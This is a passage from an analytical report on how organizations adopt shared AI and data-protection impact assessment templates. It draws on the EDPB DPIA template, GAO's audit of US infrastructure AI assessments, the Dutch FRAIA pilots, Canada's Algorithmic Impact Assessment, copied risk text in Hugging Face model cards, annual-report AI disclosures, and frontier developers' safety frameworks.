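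A borrowed scale can therefore do the same damage in the common template as on the vendor's form. The EDPB partly addresses this by noting that a risk may be unacceptable if the harm would be very severe, however unlikely it is. The duty to explain the scale may also help, because a loan officer who has to write down why five wrongful refusals a year count as "low" might notice that the reason makes sense only for a national bank.

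Lawyers and privacy professionals had mixed reactions. Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* welcomes the EDPB template because companies operating in several member states have had to work out which format each authority would accept. The law firm also expects it to raise the minimum quality of DPIAs. PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026) reports that some professionals were astonished that the board had taken almost eight years. The more serious objection to any common form, which Iwaya and colleagues raise about checklists, is that users may treat its boxes as the whole assessment.

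The EDPB planned to revise the template after the consultation but appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. National authorities are due to adopt the final version either as their only template or as what the EDPB (2026) calls a "meta-template", with which national forms must be compatible. The second option would leave room for country-specific questions and perhaps for sector-specific forms.

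Controllers may also lose their choice of method. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* reports that proposed EU legislation would have the European Commission adopt a common template and methodology, and that using them may become compulsory. Compulsory use would remove the discrepancy between the two lenders, but it would also impose any badly chosen threshold on every controller, and a controller that noticed the error could not correct it.

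### Borrowing a finished assessment

Some organizations borrow completed assessments as well as blank forms, usually because they use the same product. For example, in December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, published a DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a user's documents and email. SURF advised its members not to use the assistant for the time being. In 2025 it lowered its rating of the remaining risks but still urged caution.

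This differs from the small lender's use of its vendor's form because SURF acts for the buyers and so has little reason to understate the risks. SURF can also afford technical tests that a small college could not, and a supplier is more likely to negotiate with a whole sector than with one institution.

The GDPR still makes each institution responsible as controller. The fields in the EDPB's template give a practical idea of which answers a central assessment can and cannot supply.

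| Subject | What a central assessment can supply | What each institution must add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the product can do | What its own staff or students will use it for |
| Data | What the supplier collects and how long it keeps it | Which of its files and mailboxes the assistant can reach |
| Harm in normal use | Types of wrong answer found in tests | Who might act on a wrong answer, and about whom |
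| Safeguards | Contract terms and recommended settings | Whether its administrators have applied the settings |
| People affected | General concerns | The views of its own staff and students |
| Decision | Advice | Approval or refusal by a responsible official |

Suppose a college stores its disciplinary files in a folder that every employee can open. This has caused no harm so far because few people know the folder exists. An AI assistant that searches everything a user can open might quote those files in reply to an ordinary question. The central assessors can warn about loose permissions in general, but only the college can check its folders.

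Responsibility can also become unclear when several organizations handle the same data. Iwaya and colleagues discuss this difficulty, citing Nas's account of assessing Microsoft Office ProPlus. Customers and suppliers may disagree about whether the supplier only processes data on the customer's instructions or also decides how to use it, which would make it jointly responsible. A central assessor can settle the question for the product as a whole, but an institution that connects the product to another supplier's software has to consider it again.

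Finished assessments also go out of date. Controllers must review a DPIA at least when the risk changes, and suppliers change AI products often. A college that filed SURF's 2024 assessment and never reviewed it would have a description of a product that Microsoft has since changed, and possibly a reason to refuse it that no longer applies.

Privacy assessments of a shared product transfer better when they find a problem. If a supplier keeps personal data for too long, it does so at every institution with the same contract and settings, so one competent assessment can identify the problem for all of them. A favourable result is much less informative because it means only that the assessors found no serious problem in the product. An institution using that product could still be keeping disciplinary files in an open folder.

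## Audits and pilots: one template used by many organizations

SURF's members share a finished assessment. More often, each organization fills in its own copy of a blank form, and an auditor or researcher can compare the copies. If all the copies have the same gap, the form is a likely cause. If the copies differ, the cause is probably the systems they describe or the people who filled them in.

### Seventeen American assessments

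In October 2023, President Biden ordered the federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and food supply, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, gave them a template and a list of risk categories. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined all 17 assessments. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO drew six activities from federal guidance and judged whether each assessment had addressed them fully, partly or not at all. Most of the agencies told GAO that they had followed the DHS template.

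| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all | In the template? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the methodology | 15 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 | Yes, but without likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 | No |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 | No |

An agency needs to know the level of each risk, which combines its likelihood and impact, to decide which to deal with first. A fault that could cut off a city's water for a week is urgent if it is likely to happen within a few years, but much less so if it is nearly impossible.

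The assessments fell short on the same activities as the template. Agencies earned "fully" in 48 of 51 cases on the three activities that the template covered properly, and in no cases on the other three. Most agencies described threats, weaknesses and possible impact, but only one included likelihood. This fits the prediction that gaps in an issuer's form reappear in adopters' assessments. Microsoft's 2022 form has no likelihood scale either, so organizations that borrow it may well leave the same gap.

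The agencies also said that the 90-day deadline was a significant challenge and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI or what had gone wrong. A shortage of time alone would probably have left gaps everywhere, yet the agencies completed the parts that the template covered almost perfectly. The deadline may still have mattered, since people in a hurry are less likely to add anything to a form.

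Scarce data is a better explanation for the missing likelihoods, because nobody can say how often a system will fail when few utilities have used it. But it does not explain why ten assessments made no attempt to match mitigations to risks, which takes little more than two lists that most agencies had already written. GAO thinks the missing risk levels also contributed to the failure to match them.

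CISA may have left likelihood out of the template because it knew the agencies had no data. In that case, the lack of data caused both gaps, and a better template might have produced only guesses. GAO could not test this because it had no group of agencies using a different template.

The one team that gave likelihood without being prompted did so in 90 days, so this was possible in at least one sector. GAO did not name the sector, which may keep better records than others. Even that team did not combine likelihood with impact to give a level of risk.

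Lack of contact between the agencies and their sectors is a weaker explanation, since 17 of 18 industry councils said that an agency had asked for their views. Distance from the issuer, DHS, was not the main problem either, since DHS leads several of the sectors itself and its own assessments also lacked risk levels.

GAO checked whether each element was present, but not whether the agencies had found the risks that mattered in their sectors. CISA's three risk categories were attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Suppose a water company uses a tool to decide whose supply to cut off for unpaid bills, and the tool works as designed but disproportionately cuts off families with irregular incomes. That harm does not fit well into any of the three categories, so an agency could fill in the whole template without considering it.

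CISA revised the template in August 2024. The new version linked mitigations to particular uses, covered consequences specific to each sector and included percentages or rankings for risks. It still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS fill the remaining gaps quickly and send the update to every agency, and DHS agreed to finish by 31 March 2025.

A second round of assessments, due in January 2025, could have shown whether better questions produced better answers. But on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required them. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS said the government had paused a related infrastructure policy for review, and DHS now expected to finish by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the agencies first used the template.

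The delay shows a drawback of sharing a form. An agency that notices a missing column can add it to its own copy the same day, as one team in effect did, but the other adopters benefit only when the issuer adds it to the shared form.

### Dutch pilots with a facilitator in the room

The Dutch government gave organizations much more help with its template. Utrecht University wrote the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry in 2021. Its four parts cover why an organization wants an algorithm, what data and rules the algorithm uses, how staff will use the results, and which fundamental rights it affects. Public bodies can use it for simple rule-based software as well as for AI.

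The ministry then commissioned guided pilots, most of which took place in 2023. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots at 14 organizations, with the city of The Hague running two. The other organizations included small municipalities, two provinces, the tax administration, the military police and a private foundation that had not yet finished its pilot.

Each pilot began with a half-hour introductory call. The team then worked through the form in about five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Between three and 20 people attended each session, including lawyers, data scientists, managers and sometimes staff from the outside company that had built the algorithm.

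Facilitators came from Utrecht University or the National ICT Guild, a government group that lends technical staff to public bodies. They introduced the questions, explained unclear terms and cut off discussions that ran too long. A minute taker typed the answers into the form on a screen that everyone could see, and the group corrected them until they all agreed.

Participants valued the discussion most. Sceptics told the facilitators it had been more useful than they expected, and staff heard why colleagues in other roles had made particular choices. The outside developers explained how their algorithms worked, which helped the public bodies see risks. Some developers said they would have to charge for the extra time, however. One participant said the FRAIA had revealed problems that the organization also needed to deal with outside the project.

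Most of the complaints were about the form. Participants found some questions irrelevant, and most organizations found some ambiguous. Many did not understand the difference between the form's terms "public values" and "fundamental rights". They also could not tell when an answer was good enough, and the vast majority complained that the questions overlapped with those in a DPIA. Five hours was plenty for many teams but too short for others, who could discuss subjects like data quality only in general terms.

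In some pilots the algorithm affected no fundamental right, but the discussion raised ethical objections so serious that the team had to review the case with the people responsible. The form can miss such problems because it tests for effects on fundamental rights. An employee filling it in alone could easily have answered every question without noticing these objections. Straatman and colleagues recommend a strong facilitator who lets people raise such issues as they come up.

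Some participants expected to manage without help next time, while others wanted training or an outside facilitator, particularly for interpreting the questions and judging how severely an algorithm affects a right. Data School, the Utrecht unit that offers the form, states on its page *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* that organizations can generally use the form independently. Data School also offers a training course and facilitators, so it benefits from presenting the form as easy to use, and also when organizations need help with it.

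In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action*, an interview with two of the people behind the pilots, Straatman said that one algorithm calls for a long discussion of how staff will use it, and another for a discussion of security or accuracy. The facilitator has to notice which discussion is needed. She also said that a FRAIA often remains a one-off exercise. Rotterdam was a good exception, because the city runs a short preliminary check on every algorithm and someone has to sign off on the FRAIA's results and be accountable for them.

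These findings probably overstate how well the form works. The organizations volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers were already motivated and less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. The ministry first invited only municipalities but had to widen the invitation because too few applied. Muis had helped write the FRAIA, and Utrecht was evaluating its own template. The Utrecht team did not normally see the completed forms, so it relied on notes from the sessions and on what participants said afterwards.

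### What ten completed Dutch forms contain

A later evaluation for the same ministry covers what the pilots left out. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), at the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, read ten completed FRAIAs from five public bodies and interviewed the organizations. Each form has 57 questions, which gave them 570 answers to rate. They rated an answer complete if it covered every element of the question and gave reasons, adequate if it mentioned the main elements with little support, and incomplete if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. They could not rate some answers, mostly because they could not read them.

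| Part of the form | Questions | Complete | Adequate | Incomplete | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why: purpose and responsibilities | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| What: data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| How: use and effects | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Fundamental rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

About 30% of the answers were incomplete. Four of the ten forms were good throughout, while the other six contained many incomplete answers, often just a few keywords. The two groups differed most in the part on fundamental rights, and assessing those rights is the purpose of the exercise.

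The organizations were good at describing their own circumstances. All of them gave a complete answer about the period in which they would use the algorithm, and they did almost as well on the other questions about the setting. They had more trouble working out what the setting meant for the people affected. When describing the algorithm's effects on citizens, they often wrote about its effects on the organization instead, a mistake that Iwaya and colleagues also found in privacy impact assessments. An accurate description of the setting is therefore not enough on its own to find the risks specific to it.

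Teams answered questions about bias very differently. Some discussed the quality of their data, others listed the variables in the algorithm, and others considered discrimination. Some answers implied that good data could not be biased. In the invented example, the vendor's loan records include few seasonal workers, so the small lender would make the same mistake if it answered that the records are accurate.

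This weakens one argument for a common form, that it lets regulators compare organizations. Ten answers to the same question about bias are hard to compare if the teams understood "bias" in three different ways.

Four of the five organizations had appointed someone to guide the process, and three of them had hired that person from outside. Blijden and colleagues could not always link the amount of guidance to the quality of the form. The guides mostly kept the sessions running smoothly, but the teams lacked knowledge of human rights law. Most of the organizations had no lawyer in that field, and only one could afford a specialist.

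The same organizations handled privacy much better. The six privacy assessments they supplied were all reasonable to excellent, and a thorough one sometimes accompanied a hasty FRAIA. Staff said they could turn to regulators' guidance for privacy but had little to go on for fundamental rights. Years of practice and the legal duty to do DPIAs probably helped too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of guidance. It does suggest that a general lack of diligence doesn't fully explain the weaker FRAIAs, since organizations that were careless about everything would have poor privacy assessments too.

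The exercise could be useful even when the form was poorly completed. All five organizations said that the FRAIA had started an ethical discussion, and several useful points from the meetings never reached the document. Blijden and colleagues conclude that the paperwork can understate the value of the process. That is plausible, but the evidence is volunteers' accounts of their own work. An unrecorded discussion is also little use to a citizen who later wants to know why an official trusted the algorithm.

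The form was an interactive PDF. When organizations saved it in a fixed format, the text boxes no longer scrolled, so the ends of long answers became unreadable. One organization had already moved the questions into a Word document.

The evaluation provides little evidence about whether FRAIAs change decisions. The interview questions included whether an organization had done a FRAIA and then concluded that it could not use the algorithm, but the report does not give the answers. The sample is also small and probably better than average, since the ministry invited dozens of organizations and only five sent in forms.

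Utrecht published a second version of the FRAIA in February 2026, too late for Blijden and colleagues to assess. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), Utrecht simplified the form, moved the explanations into a separate document and marked the questions that correspond to the EU AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

The new instructions include much of what the facilitators had learned. In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) recommend that four to seven people meet in person under a discussion leader, and they say the fourth part requires a lawyer who can research fundamental rights. They also tell teams to finish with advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. An organization abroad that translated only the questions would miss these recommendations.

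The second version also has more precise questions about context, including where the organization will use the algorithm, such as in a particular area or on a particular group, and whether the training data represent that setting. The small lender would have trouble avoiding the question about training data. But Gerards and colleagues warn that the questions can be hard to answer for generative AI, because a public body that buys a ready-made model usually cannot find out what data the supplier used or what biases the model has. Utrecht's questions work best for organizations that know how their algorithm was made, and many adopters of AI lack that information.

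### Canada's compulsory form

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, unlike the FRAIA, is compulsory and calculates a score. The directive requiring it took effect in April 2019 and applies to about 400 federal institutions, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting the NIST framework to Canada.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) contrasts Canada's form with others, including Microsoft's, because the website scores the answers to its closed questions as the user fills them in. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a system is at level I if it scores up to 25% of the maximum, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV above that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

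This gives the form a direct effect that neither the DHS template nor the FRAIA has. A department may be able to automate the final decision if its system scores 50%, but not if it scores 51%. Closed questions also leave less room for the different readings that the Dutch researchers found. But staff can watch the score rise and see which answer would take it over a threshold, so they have a reason to choose the milder answer wherever the wording leaves doubt. They could do this without lying, and a reader of the published result could not tell.

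Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least count them. Research Money's early report *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper's finding that the only published assessment was written by the Treasury Board, which issues the form. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later put the number at 18, and the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, counted 22 by August 2024.

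Some of the published assessments concern serious decisions. The Open Government Portal lists one for tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees and another for software that supports decisions on veterans' disability benefits. In August 2025, the immigration department added an assessment of facial recognition in the passport programme.

The total of 22 assessments from about 400 institutions does not show how many departments have skipped one, because there is no count of the systems that need an assessment. Many institutions may have no system that the directive covers, and *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems already in use. The government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409, but 86% of them serve internal purposes, and the directive may not apply to all of them.

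There is less evidence on quality. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who works on the form, said that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Deshaies also suggested that they tended to be more robust when a department worked with the Treasury Board team, which is optional. That agrees with the Dutch participants who wanted outside help. But Deshaies is not an independent judge of the team's help, and departments that ask for it may be more careful to begin with.

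The Treasury Board has also changed the form and the rules around it. A draft consultation paper, the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed the timing of publication and the effects on clients among the problems to solve. Amendments in April 2023 required departments to publish the assessment and peer review findings before launching a system. An update the same year required them to consider how a system affects particular groups, including those defined by geography, language, disability or economic status. A similar question on a lender's form would give the lender good reason to consider farm workers.

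The improvements have lengthened the form from 85 questions to 106. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the earlier version, which had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. Dutch users, by contrast, wanted fewer questions, and Blijden and colleagues advised the ministry to cut repetition so that teams would have time for the part on rights.

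The Canadian government offers its form under an open licence, so any organization may reuse it. A company that did so would get the questions and thresholds, but no law would require it to have a human make the final decision at level III. Unless the company adopted that rule itself, a level III score would not change how the decision is made.

### Questions, facilitators and time

The American and Dutch results together suggest that leaving a question out of a template harms an assessment more reliably than including it helps. No agency fully carried out an activity that the DHS template didn't cover. Teams using the FRAIA still gave incomplete answers about 30% of the time, and more often on the questions about rights. The two results are not strictly comparable, because GAO's auditors and the Dutch researchers used different standards. But an adopter can reasonably expect a good list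 of questions to prevent some omissions without ensuring good answers.

Facilitators seem to help with a different problem. In the pilots they gave people room to raise objections that the form did not cover, and they stopped one department's view from going unchallenged. But the ten completed forms show that knowing how to run a meeting does not equip a facilitator to tell a team whether its interference with a right is proportionate. Organizations with little money might therefore do better to spend it on a few hours with a specialist in the subject and ask a colleague from another department to chair the discussion.

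Whether the amount of time matters is less clear. The American agencies had 90 days, and the Dutch organizations took between a week and 18 months to complete a FRAIA. Blijden and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the complexity of the case and the difficulty of getting everyone into one room, so a longer process is not necessarily more careful.

The timing of an assessment probably matters more than its length. Dutch staff compared assessing an algorithm already in use to catching up on overdue maintenance, and said the people in the meeting had often not helped build it. They found it hard to discuss why the organization needed an algorithm it had been running for years. The pilots had the same weakness, since almost all of them covered existing algorithms.

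None of these studies compared similar organizations with and without a facilitator, or with two different forms. The DHS template reached every agency at once, and the Dutch pilots all had guidance. A ministry that introduces a new form could learn much more by giving a facilitator to a random half of the organizations and asking independent experts to look for risks that each team missed. This would cost little more than the Dutch pilots and would directly measure how well teams detect risks, which neither GAO's checklist nor the participants' opinions can do.

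## Text analysis: how much of completed documents is copied

The consultants who evaluated the Dutch FRAIA rated 570 answers by hand. Researchers can use software to compare hundreds of thousands of completed documents for copied wording, but the comparison cannot show whether a copied sentence is true of the organization that copied it.

### Three ways to detect a copy

The simplest test looks for exact duplicates, texts that match character for character. It produces almost no false matches, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed.

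Fuzzy matching gives credit for partial matches. A common formula doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total number of characters in both texts. Suppose one lender writes "The tool may wrongly refuse seasonal workers" and another writes "The tool may wrongly refuse salaried workers". Each sentence has 44 characters, of which 39 match, so the score is 2 × 39 ÷ 88, or 89%.

A third method compares meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program treats each list as a direction in space and calculates the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. This method can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, but it also gives high scores to texts that two careful people wrote independently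 about the same risk.

Fuzzy matching and comparisons of meaning both require researchers to choose the score above which two texts count as duplicates. At a 75% threshold for fuzzy matching, the two lenders' sentences would count as the same risk, although they concern different people. Context-specific risks are especially easy to lose this way, because the local detail may be only one word.

### What the 96% figure contains

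The largest study of copied risk text, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), examined Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, as it stood in July 2024. Many of the models have a model card, a short standard document with sections on uses, limits and risks.

The researchers searched the site's 461,181 model cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias and related subjects, and 64,116 cards (14%) had one. Removing exact duplicates left only 2,672 different texts, so the other 61,444 sections (96%) were duplicates. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several of the same researchers, describes this as 96% of the cards copying their risk content from a small set of others.

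The counts in the catalog study show that most of the tens of thousands of developers had not pasted in anything, although that description suggests they copied somebody else's risk analysis.

| Content of the risk section | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's default text, not filled in | 52,983 | 83% |
| Other text without real risk information, such as a reference to another card | 1,465 | 2% |
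| Real content that duplicates another card | 6,996 | 11% |
| Real content, counting each different text once | 2,672 | 4% |

The default text is a prompt for developers to describe the model's risks. Hugging Face's software can generate a card automatically when a developer uploads a model, so many developers may never have read the prompt. In terms of the four stages, these cards show adoption without completion, and some of the developers did not choose to adopt the template.

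Of the 9,668 sections with real content, 6,996 (72%) were duplicates. Copying is common among developers who provide any risk information, but this copying accounts for only about a ninth of the headline figure. The 72% is more likely to be too low than too high, because some of the 2,672 distinct texts counted as real content may only refer to another card in different words. Exact matching also counts lightly edited copies as original, and Rao and colleagues noticed many of those.

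The paper compares the 2024 cards with 32,111 cards from October 2022. It gives two figures for how many of the 2022 cards had a risk section, 5,546 and 4,546. The higher figure fits the 17.3% that the paper also reports, but the later calculations use the lower one. After subtracting 367 sections without risk information, the rest contained only 322 different texts, so 92% to 94% were duplicates, depending on which figure is used.

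The headline share of duplicates was 95% in 2022 and 96% in 2024, but the reason for it changed. In 2022, most cards with a risk section had real text copied from another card. By 2024, most had only the default text. Rao and colleagues suggest that risk reporting may have become worse. They are right about completion, since the share of all cards with any real risk content fell from at least 13% to 2%. But copying became less common among cards with real content, where the share of duplicates fell from over 90% to 72%.

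Counting every card equally also gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. *RiskRAG* cites an earlier analysis of the 32,111 cards, in which 39% of the 100 most downloaded models had a section on risks and limitations, compared with 17% overall. A company choosing a popular model is therefore more likely to find some risk information than the averages suggest.

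### Text that a model can rightly inherit

Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer trained an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Rao and colleagues suspect that these developers often reuse the original model's risk section. If so, some of the copying is reasonable. A model that works poorly in Swahili will probably still do so after fine-tuning on English legal documents, and deleting the warning would be worse than copying it. The same reasoning supports sharing an assessment such as SURF's.

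Further training also adds new data and usually a new purpose. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general language model to summarize loan applications, and the new model tends to leave out income from summer work. The original developer could not have known about this, so an exact copy of the original risk section cannot mention it. Exact copying is therefore a sign that the developer added nothing about the new model in that section. Sometimes there is nothing to add, for example when the developer has only compressed a model to run on smaller computers.

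Rao and colleagues did not compare each card with that of the model it came from, so nobody knows how much of the 72% is reasonable. Such a comparison would also need to give credit to cards that send readers to the original's risk section. Rao and colleagues counted these cards as having no real risk information, but counted cards with a pasted copy as having some. A reference may serve readers better than a copy, because they will see any later corrections.

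### Risks that the cards leave out

Copying would matter less if the copied text covered the right risks. Rao and colleagues compared the model cards with the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which had 869 cases of harm or failure, mostly from news reports. A language model sorted the model cards' risks and the incidents into seven categories, while the repository's risks already had labels assigned by people.

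| Category | Model cards | Research | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The two remaining categories, bias and technical failure, made up 81% of the risks in model cards but only 51% of recorded incidents. Developers see these problems when they test a model, but they are much less likely to see what a stranger will do with it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including a case where criminals used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada. One developer of a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which is accurate but gives a buyer no idea who might misuse the faces or how.

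Copying may have contributed to this gap. The comparison includes duplicate cards, so a risk that one popular card omits is also missing from every copy. Similarly, agencies in the American infrastructure assessments left out what the template left out. But developers could also overlook fraud independently, and Rao and colleagues did not publish the comparison without the duplicates.

The incident figures are also an imperfect standard. Journalists are more likely to report a fake video than a slow loss of jobs, and the small lender's refusals would probably never reach a newspaper. The low share of social and economic harm among incidents is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry about it too much. The gap on malicious use is harder to attribute to press coverage, since researchers and journalists both give it far more attention than developers do.

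### AI risks in company annual reports

Model cards come from developers, while annual reports cover many more organizations that only use AI. Listed companies must describe their main risks in these reports. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported an AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings by US public companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies. They found that vague, general wording was common in all the groups they sampled, from the largest technology firms to companies that had just begun to mention AI, but they did not count how much of the text was generic.

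Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, do give one for the United Kingdom. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. The model rated each passage on a three-point scale:

- Boilerplate: standard wording that could appear in almost any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".
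- Moderate: the company names a particular area of risk, such as new regulation, but does not explain how the harm would occur or what it is doing about it.
- Substantive: the company describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

In 2025, 643 of 1,561 company reports (41.2%) mentioned AI risk. Of those 643, only 67 (4.3% of all reports) were rated substantive, while 79% were rated moderate and about 11% boilerplate. Whether most of these statements are "generic" depends on the definition. Few are empty, but the moderate and boilerplate statements, about nine in ten, give little detail about how the risk arises at the company or what the company has done about it.

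Each report received the rating that most of its passages shared, so a report with one detailed passage and three vaguer ones counted as moderate. More than 4.3% of reports may therefore include some useful detail. Jaworski and Sutton checked the software against one person's reading of 474 passages, but the agreement figures they emphasize cover the type of mention and the category of risk, not this rating. They describe the line between moderate and substantive as inherently subjective.

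Neither study measured copying. Vague wording doesn't show that a sentence was copied, because a company can write vague sentences itself and copy very specific ones from a competitor. Comparing the wording across companies would show whether it was copied. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of US filings in which risk sections drafted with more AI were more standardized and less specific to the company, so a shared writing tool may also partly explain vague wording.

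The number of British reports with an AI risk grew 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, yet the substantive share has stayed at about 10% since 2023. Companies that joined later do not seem to have lowered the average, contrary to the prediction that late adopters put in less effort. This is only a rough test, because a 2025 report may come from a company that first mentioned AI risk years earlier.

Companies also have good reasons to write vaguely in public. Jaworski and Sutton point out that specific statements can create legal liability or alarm investors, so a company may have a thorough assessment in its files and one bland paragraph in its annual report. However, Trinity College Dublin's *2025 Decoding AI Disclosure Report* found that Europe's 50 largest companies gave significantly more information about AI policies, oversight and risk management than a year earlier.

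Annual reports are a poor source of context-specific risks because companies write them for investors. A bank might mention the risk that rejected applicants will sue, but it has no duty to explain who they are. Jaworski and Sutton confirmed descriptions of actual harm caused by AI in only four of the 9,821 reports. Small organizations hardly appear. On AIM, the London market for smaller companies, 6.4% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the main market.

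### Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish their own safety frameworks. These describe how the companies will test models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what they will do if a test finds one. Unlike the American agencies, the developers did not start from one compulsory form, so any similarity between their frameworks needs another explanation.

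*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares 12 frameworks. The December 2025 version lists nine common elements.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows its framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
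| Capability levels that require new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, while Cohere has only four. Most companies cover the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, the risk closest to the small lender's problem.

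Frameworks with the same elements can differ in the strength of their commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The six companies with all nine elements scored from 18% (Microsoft) to 34% (Anthropic).

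Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best provision from any of the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54%, far above the best actual score. Companies that copied each other's strongest provisions would have scored closer to 54%, so if they have imitated each other, they have mostly imitated the outline.

They also share weaknesses. Nine of the 12 monitor two to four areas of risk, but most do not explain why they chose those areas or left out others. Almost all scored zero on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

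These scores describe what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write the framework of third-placed G42. In the Future of Life Institute's separate *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI again had the best marks for their frameworks, a B- and a C+.

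Similarity between AI developers' frameworks is less worrying than similarity between lenders' or hospitals' assessments. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends mainly on the model, so developers have good reason to ask the same questions. Because these frameworks focus on the model, a hospital that borrowed one would learn almost nothing from it about its own patients.

### Imitation, shared promises and law

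Legal requirements cannot explain why the frameworks were originally alike. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. When METR first compared three frameworks, in August 2024, all three already had capability levels, tests, security measures and conditions for stopping. California did not pass SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, until September 2025.

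Lawmakers probably took the structure from the companies, at least in part. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both ask developers to define levels of risk or capability, as the companies' early frameworks did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the emerging consensus as a "coevolution" of governments and companies.

Companies published some of the later frameworks to keep a shared promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published a framework.

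Companies have also had some of the same advisers. METR offers to help developers with their policies, and its *Published company policies* includes example drafts, which it describes as illustrative only. SaferAI has also worked for G42. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure, but neither case shows how much of the advisers' wording the companies copied.

Competition has recently pushed several frameworks in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. METR's counts from December 2025 predate some of these changes, including Anthropic's February 2026 policy update. DiMaggio and Powell gave market competition a small role in making organizations alike, but here it seems to matter a good deal. If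 every company's promise depends on what its rivals do, one company's retreat gives the others a reason to follow.

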